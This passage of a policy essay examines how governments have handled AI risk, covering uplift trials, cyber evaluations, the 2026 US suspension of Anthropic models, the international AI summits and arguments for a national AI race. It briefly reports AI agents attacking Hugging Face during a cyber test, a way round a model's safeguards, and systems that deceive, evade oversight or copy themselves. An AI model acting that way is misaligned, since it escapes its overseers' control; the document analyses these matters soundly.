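| Evidence | Past attacks without AI, and mixed results on how much AI adds | Strong results in simulations, and some real intrusions | Worrying behaviour in tests and incidents, but no catastrophe to point to |
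| Responsible body | Health, police and defence agencies | Signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies | None with clear authority, though some institutes study it |
| Main remedy | Safeguards on models, control of dangerous materials, medical preparation | Software repairs and restricted access to the best models | Slower development or a halt, which rivals would have to share |

A government can apply the remedies in the first two columns and still want its own companies to build the world's most capable model.

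### What the trials and tests found

Better evidence explains why governments accept the threat of cyberattacks, but not why they accept the threat of bioweapons. The largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with the steps needed to make a virus found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

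The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps. Only nine people finished the core sequence, far fewer than the researchers had expected, so the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested only novices, who used models from mid-2025. Trained biologists may be the greater worry, because they can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

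Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a more alarming result on a narrower task. It found that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. A plan is only the first step, and most of the people in the trial failed at the lab work.

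The evidence on hacking is much stronger. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. The next two models it reported on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. It also completed a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports. In later tests it succeeded in six of ten attempts, and it completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's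 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The networks in the first of these evaluations had no active defenders, so the results may overstate what the model could do to a well-protected company. Another doubt, reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 weakened both objections, because the target was a real company.

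On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety rules. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company had first treated a model as "High", the level below, seven months earlier. It began releasing Astra two days after the announcement, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

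Governments have taken the threat of AI-assisted biological weapons seriously even though the evidence about AI's contribution is inconclusive. Part of the reason is that officials already accept that biological weapons are dangerous, so people warning about them have to show only that AI makes the danger somewhat worse. Those who warn about loss of control have to persuade officials that a new kind of danger exists.

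### From safety to security

Two governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies in 2025. Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

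The American institute changed more. Under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had a remit covering national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was now to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also examine adversaries' AI systems for back doors and other dangers, and resist what Lutnick called burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Nobody can demonstrate human extinction in advance, so a strict reading of "demonstrable" would exclude the largest danger. The parts about adversaries and foreign regulators also fit national securitization, in which rivals are the problem.

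The new name changed less of the work in Britain, so governments can evidently use the same label for quite different priorities. The institute's mission is now to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and AISI still lists alignment and control, two fields that aim to keep AI systems under human direction, among the solutions it works on. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its field as "AI safety and security research". Two months after the name change, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself without human help. In May 2026 it released a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, which it lists beside its work on cyber abilities.

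### The American suspension of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes as his administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

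Trump had rejected a draft in May that allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to concern that the draft could make the United States less competitive. The signed order states that it gives no power to create licences or permits for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

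Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the department's permission before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

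Evidence for the episode also comes from sources other than Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An American official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Bloomberg published the text four days later. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

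*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' differing accounts of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Fear of cyberattacks may not have been the only motive for the order, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, celebrated it.

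The instrument was ordinary, but this use of it was arguably extraordinary. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. But Rozenshtein writes that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these legal grounds against every foreign person "without precedent".

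Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the measure's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict users everywhere. It also treated access to a model as an export, although a user who only sends questions and receives answers never obtains the model itself. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On balance, the measure was extraordinary, though brief. One department sent a secret letter, without a new law or a hearing, and a product used around the world became unavailable the same day.

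However, the measure protected a nation, not humanity. Commerce objected to who might use Anthropic's models, and didn't tell the company to stop training more capable ones. American organisations that run critical infrastructure were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said his department had worked with the company to "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The episode is strong evidence that the United States will take emergency action over AI when it sees a threat to national security, but it is no evidence that the government accepts the warning about extinction.

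### Stepping stone or displacement

One hypothesis is that by dealing with hackers and terrorists, governments acquire the experts, powers and habits they would need to prevent a loss of control over AI. A rival hypothesis is that governments spend political effort on these narrower threats that they need for the larger one. The remedies for the narrower threats are secrecy, restricted access and national advantage, which do not stop the race to build more capable systems.

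The technical case for the stepping stone is good. An AI system that people could not stop would probably have to break into computers, copy itself and hide what it was doing, so measuring a model's hacking ability also measures part of the larger danger. The attack on Hugging Face, one of the clearest signs so far that developers can fail to contain their own systems, began during a cyber test.

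Officials have also gained practice in delaying a model's release. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI agreed in June, at the government's request, to offer GPT-5.6 first to partners the administration had approved, and that Anthropic promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. A government that can hold back a model for its hacking ability could also hold back one that evades its testers. But the June order selects models by cyber ability alone, so a deceptive model with mediocre hacking ability might escape attention.

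The remedies make displacement more likely. Classified tests can't reassure Chinese officials, who will never see the results, and a list of trusted American partners gives Beijing another reason to want its own models. Even a suspension of less than three weeks drew complaints that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), and OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

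In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk to replace the demanding standards of older safety engineering with vague ones of their own. They think this speeds up military use of AI systems that are neither safe nor secure. They contrast it with the Cold War, when the United States was also in an arms race but the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed numerical limits on the risk of death from nuclear power. Regulators have no agreed limit of that kind for AI. Khlaaf and West regard extinction as speculative and are not asking for more attention to it. But if they are right, treating AI as a national security matter does not guarantee careful testing, even against narrower threats such as bioweapons and cyberattacks.

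Displacement also requires that efforts to prevent human extinction had something to lose. Before 2025, neither institute could stop a company from training or releasing a model, so they lost stated priorities rather than powers when they were renamed. The American institute might not have survived under a president hostile to AI regulation if it had kept its old remit. The stepping-stone hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well for technical skills, but poorly for the willingness to restrain one's own side. There would be much better evidence that this willingness had carried over if a government delayed a model because its developers could not control it, and also denied it to its own armed forces.

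The prospects look weaker between rivals. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that practical cooperation rarely changes how leaders see a strategic rival, and cites Europe's long reliance on Russian gas, which did not alter Moscow's calculations about NATO. The United States and China might share warnings about criminal hackers for years and still race to build the most capable system.

The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons gives some support to both hypotheses. It was a form of access control, and the superpowers' combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. But it also committed the superpowers to negotiate about their own weapons, and they agreed to limits on them in 1972. No American measure of June 2026 contains a similar promise about the models the United States itself builds.

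## Catastrophic risk at the AI summits, from Bletchley to Paris and after

Since November 2023 governments have held four summits on AI and agreed a joint text at each. The summits are the closest that states have come to hearing the warning about AI as a group. None of the texts is binding, so they show what governments were willing to acknowledge jointly, which may be much more than they would act on.

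The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) after the first meeting. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the three agreements that governments reached in South Korea. The AI Action Summit in Paris produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi Declaration.

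| Summit | Who signed | Words on catastrophic harm | What they promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared research on the risks, and further summits | An international scientific report and three more summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU; China in neither group | "severe risks", including systems that "evade human oversight" | Proposals for risk thresholds before Paris | No thresholds in the Paris statement |
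| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | None; only "risks of AI to information integrity" | Wider access to AI, and study of its effects on jobs and energy | A UN scientific panel, which the signatories had supported |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, China and Russia | None; the nearest phrase is "potential security aspects" | Voluntary sharing of AI tools and research | Preparations for a summit in Geneva in 2027 |

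### What governments accepted at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, brought governments to Bletchley Park five months after the heads of leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Some members of his own party objected to inviting China, but the Chinese government came and signed the summit's declaration. The declaration named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of danger. The United States signed too, so both countries acknowledged that an AI system might do catastrophic harm without anyone intending it.

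The governments that signed the declaration did not mention extinction, and the measures they promised were ordinary. Each country would make its own policies, which might differ "based on national circumstances", and all should weigh the benefits of innovation. On the most advanced systems, they promised to work together to understand the risks and to act "as appropriate". Two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, and it did not loosen them afterwards.

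Bletchley therefore counts as partial acceptance on Sears's second test, much like the 1992 climate convention. Governments recognised a danger without giving it priority over their rivalry. Russia, which Sears also counted as a great power, did not take part.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss how to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies as participants, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later, so practical cooperation was between the US and its allies from the start.

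### The promises made in Seoul

Ministers in Seoul described loss of control more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They recognised that a severe risk could come from a system that deceived people, got round its safeguards or copied itself without human permission. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their agreement.

The ministers also planned to define when a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains such thresholds. The ministers had written only of an "ambition", so they broke no firm promise, but this was the most specific task governments set themselves at any of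 the summits.

Sixteen companies went further in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of which is held by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed, as did Zhipu, a Chinese company whose government had stayed out of the ministers' agreement. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

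This promise comes closer than anything else in the summit texts to an extraordinary measure in Sears's sense, because a company that kept it might have to abandon its best product. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. It may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly. About a dozen companies eventually published frameworks of this kind. Governments announced the commitments but did not agree to enforce them.

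### Opportunity in Paris and New Delhi

In Paris, governments turned to energy, jobs, market concentration and access to AI. In their statement, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added none. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity, which mainly concerns false or misleading content. As at the earlier summits, they limited the statement to civil uses of AI, this time in a footnote, so the summits have left out the military competition that matters most in Sears's theory.

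Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that established companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He also said that the United States intended to keep its lead, and cautioned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. These last two points clearly fit Sears's national account, but much of the rest was a commercial argument that did not depend on there being a rival country.

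The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, The Tribune reported. The British government said it was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, whereas Vance had complained of too much regulation. Critics suspected Britain of following Washington, which the British government denied. The French list of signatories numbers 58 countries, though it includes Estonia twice. Two days later, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the total at 61.

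The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". Its passage on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States and Britain signed this time, as did Russia, for the first time. This makes it the only summit text that all three of Sears's great powers have endorsed, and it never mentions catastrophic danger. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The week was "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and disappointed some who had hoped that middle powers would gain a say over a technology that American and Chinese companies dominate.

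### Why the warning disappeared from the texts

Donald Trump's return to the White House three weeks before Paris explains Vance's speech and the American refusal, but not what some sixty other governments agreed to sign. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that officials in Brussels had a text ready for adoption by 7 February, four days before Vance spoke. In May 2024, almost six months before Trump's election, the leaders in Seoul had already called the French meeting the "AI Action Summit" and treated innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety.

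Competition from China became more urgent on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. A week later Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. This helped those who argued that restraint would let China take the lead. But R1 came out only three weeks before the Paris summit, after the French had chosen their theme.

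The host's industrial aims fit the dates better. President Emmanuel Macron wanted France to become a centre of AI development, and he announced €109 billion in planned investment at the summit. India also wanted investors. A government that has spent months attracting AI companies to its capital has little reason to open the meeting by discussing whether their products could cause a catastrophe.

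Doubts about the evidence probably mattered less. Shortly before the Paris summit, an international scientific report recorded wide disagreement among experts about the likelihood of loss of control. But governments with doubts could have called for more research, as the ministers did in Seoul. The language weakened again between Paris and New Delhi, although researchers were finding more cases of deceptive behaviour in AI models.

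Poorer countries had a different complaint, that they were being left out. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%, according to UN panel figures in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. As the summits grew from 28 countries to 90, more of the participants had this worry and no leading AI company to restrain. Their arrival explains why access to AI took up more of the texts, but not why catastrophic harm had to be dropped, since the Bletchley declaration had covered both catastrophic harm and the digital divide.

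The host's aims and the wider membership best explain the new agenda. The change of government in Washington helps explain why that agenda lasted, because the country with the most advanced AI companies no longer wanted to return to the old one. So it was mainly economic opportunity that displaced the warning, as economic growth did in climate policy. Fear of a rival, the obstacle Sears emphasised, was a secondary influence at the summits.

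### Whether "safety" means the same thing everywhere

Even the agreement at Bletchley may have been shallower than the signatures suggest. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* compares official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Its researchers, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang, used a program that moves a window of 15 words through each text and records which terms appear in it together. They measured the strength of each link with a statistic called normalised pointwise mutual information:

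NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they never appear apart. Guo and Zhang then built a network of terms for each government and looked for the terms with the most links and the terms linked to other well-connected terms.

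The term closest to "safety" in the European texts was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38, followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability", at 0.24. The most influential terms were mainly about certifying products in Europe, about sectors such as education and finance in the United States, and about generated content and its labelling in China. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use a shared vocabulary to regulate different things. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it would hinder cooperation even among governments that sincerely wanted it.

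The American result is weaker than it looks because it seems to rest on a single use of "robustness". The word appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, exactly the number a single use would produce if the window moves one word at a time. The European link with health is much firmer, since "health" appears in 975 windows. Part of the Chinese difference comes from the language, because one Chinese word covers the meanings of two English words. The choice of documents also affects the results, since a law on certifying products will use many certification terms whatever its drafters think about extinction.

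Guo and Zhang also studied what governments wrote, and they acknowledge that enforcement may differ, so the evidence that practices diverge is indirect. Their study gives good reason not to assume that governments agree on a particular policy because they signed a statement about "safety". It does not show that governments could not agree on a narrow limit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how many missile launchers each could have, despite having very different institutions and ideas of security.

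A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing suspects that the disagreement is partly deliberate, arguing in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) that governments compete to define the danger. On this view, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, while China calls AI safety a "global public good" to challenge Western dominance. The description of the United States was already out of date, since Vance had dismissed such talk in Paris seven months earlier. If the talk had served American interests so well, his government would have had a reason to continue it. But Chinese officials who share the scholar's suspicion may still see an American proposal for restraint as an attempt to control the terms.

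### What survived

The scientific work continued after the language of the declarations changed. Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and another in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The leaders in Seoul said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies, but the New Delhi Declaration does not mention the report.

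The same leaders proposed a network of government institutes to study and test AI. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. Britain and the United States later dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and the network did the same in December 2025. It now describes its field as measurement, evaluation and science. The members can still compare testing methods, but they have no power over what companies build.

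The United Nations made the largest addition, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Governments had reaffirmed their support for both at the Paris summit. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

The panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026. Bengio, its co-chair, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A sceptical government could dismiss him as a campaigner because of the public warnings he has signed, but the panel's procedure makes that somewhat harder. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the members,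 who come from 37 countries, included a finding only if it had broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

In September the panel published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It concluded that stopping this attack does not ensure that people can keep control of more capable agents (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassurance. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the UN's usual term for joint action by states against a common threat. That comes close to a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, but the panel, like other UN bodies, cannot make the great powers act.

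The first UN dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, spoke there for about forty states that campaign for freedom online. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge. The government has set aside almost six million francs for it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. The Swiss have chosen two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host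 Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The second priority brings safety back onto the programme, but it covers how people use AI, whereas the warnings about loss of control are mainly about what companies build.

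## How warnings about AI's power gave states reasons to race

Governments dropped the danger of catastrophe from the summit texts, but some kept the part of the warning that said AI will be immensely powerful. Anyone who argues that AI could destroy humanity has to argue this too. A leader can believe it, doubt that humans would lose control, and decide that his country must build such a system first. If enough leaders do so, the people warning about AI will have helped cause the race they fear.

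### From a warning to a race

The mechanism has four steps:

1. Scientists or company leaders warn that AI will be powerful enough to threaten everyone.
2. Officials conclude that the first state to have it will dominate all the others.
3. They choose speed over restraint, because the outcome they now fear most is a rival's victory.
4. The rival sees them hurry, suspects hostile intentions and hurries too, which seems to confirm their original fear.

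If the warning is true, the second step is a mistake. A state can dominate others with an AI system only if it can control that system, and the people giving the warning doubt that it can.

Few of the older dangers could have given states a reason to race, since no government stood to gain power from a thinner ozone layer. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an extremely powerful bomb. The letter helped to start the research that became the Manhattan Project. Six years later Szilárd petitioned President Truman about the use of the bomb. But Szilárd had originally wanted the United States to work on it, whereas most people who warn about AI want companies to slow down.

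The dispute over chips offers some evidence for the fourth step. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which American restrictions make China try harder, and China's efforts then justify more restrictions. After the United States limited chip sales in 2022, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. But that was the third such fund, and the first dates from 2014, so American controls probably strengthened a policy that China already had.

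### Laboratories founded out of fear

Companies went through a similar sequence before governments did. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, ranked AI first among the century's risks. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He also raised the idea of a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

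The founders of several later AI companies also thought that somebody would build the technology anyway, and that it was better for a careful company to do it. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. Musk started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to its competitors. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

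The founders had other motives too, including money, scientific ambition and personal rivalry. But the fear of unsafe AI gave each new company a purpose that helped it attract researchers and donors or investors, and each company added a competitor. This is the best-documented part of the mechanism because the founders wrote down their reasons, sometimes privately. The founding of these companies also influenced governments later, since OpenAI made ChatGPT.

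### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

The fullest argument for a national race came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who wrote of a danger to the "free world". In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected superintelligence before the end of the decade and forecast that the US government would be running its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028.

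In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people in defeating the world's fourth-largest army. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by letting a state find and disable its enemy's submarines. He also thinks China could catch up by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories.

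Aschenbrenner accepts that people may be unable to fully control superintelligent systems, and that the United States might have to stop for six months at a critical moment to make them safer. He treats this as another reason for speed, because a country with a two-year lead could pause and stay ahead, while one with a two-month lead could not. In his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted safety rules.

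Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an earlier safety treaty "fanciful". The arms cuts of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state that cheated on a treaty could win everything. This is a serious objection to a joint halt, though its strength depends on how large an advantage a short lead would bring and how quickly other states could detect cheating. The same uncertainty affects his own plan, because a rival that expected to lose everything might attack before the American lead became secure. He expects strong incentives to strike first.

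### Futerman's criticism

A month later, in *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin (2024), used Sears's theory to respond to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly referred to the risk AI poses to humanity, while three described an "existential race" with China. In his reading, Aschenbrenner treats China as the threat and wants to protect the United States, or at most the free world.

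The counts are suggestive but crude, because they miss passages in which Aschenbrenner warns of "self-destruction" or of humanity's "mutual annihilation". His own summary of his position, in *Parting Thoughts*, is better evidence. He lists three principles: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". Only the third concerns a danger that everyone shares, and he calls that danger manageable.

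Futerman also accuses Aschenbrenner of circular reasoning. Aschenbrenner dismisses calls for an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way", then says the US can't simply pause because it needs to lead. If a pause were possible, much of the case for treating AI as a contest would disappear, so he needs an independent reason to rule it out. His doubts about a treaty give him part of that reason, but they concern a tight race between two governments that already understand the stakes.

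More importantly, Futerman argues that the essay helps create the race it describes. He calls it performative because an author who persuades officials that a race is inevitable makes them more likely to start one. He adds that Aschenbrenner expects AGI to require enormous government-backed investment. Without the alarm about China, governments might not spend the money, AGI might take longer, and governments would give up less by pausing.

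This is plausible but requires evidence that somebody acted on the essay. Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it a few months later, so it reached people close to power, but it is much harder to show that it changed a policy.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 a body that advises Congress proposed something close to what Aschenbrenner had forecast. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was "a Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defence to give their supplies a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 members, from both parties, approved the report.

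Critics who read the full document, which runs to almost 800 pages, found that it mentioned AGI only where the commission recommended building it and gave no evidence that China was racing towards it. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This reasoning allows an official to start a race without evidence that any other country is racing.

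Axios also asked Kuiken how he had accounted for the concern that humans could lose control of AGI. "I would rather have the United States government with this capability," he replied, adding that he preferred American democracy to the Chinese government. He acknowledged risks to confront along the way. His answer is the clearest official example of the second step, because he responded to a question about humans losing control of AGI by saying which government he wanted to have it.

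The interview doesn't show that warnings of extinction inspired the proposal. Kuiken was answering a question, and he justified the programme by saying that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI. Aschenbrenner could have had some influence, since the commission finished its research in October 2024, four months after he published. But Congress created the commission to study the security implications of trade with China, so its members would have looked for a Chinese threat anyway.

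### The AI Action Plan

President Trump ordered a national plan for AI three days after he returned to office. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the order's stated aims, which were human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump's advisers released the plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in July at an event called "Winning the AI Race". It contains more than 90 policy actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*.

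Its introduction describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. In a White House (2025) press release, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable", citing prosperity and security.

The plan kept some concerns of AI safety researchers but gave them a different purpose. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it proposed research into how models work and how to control them. It argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, and that understanding them better would let the armed forces use AI systems "to their fullest potential". It also wanted to test whether American models could help with cyberattacks and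 weapons, partly because foreign adversaries would soon have models with similar capabilities.

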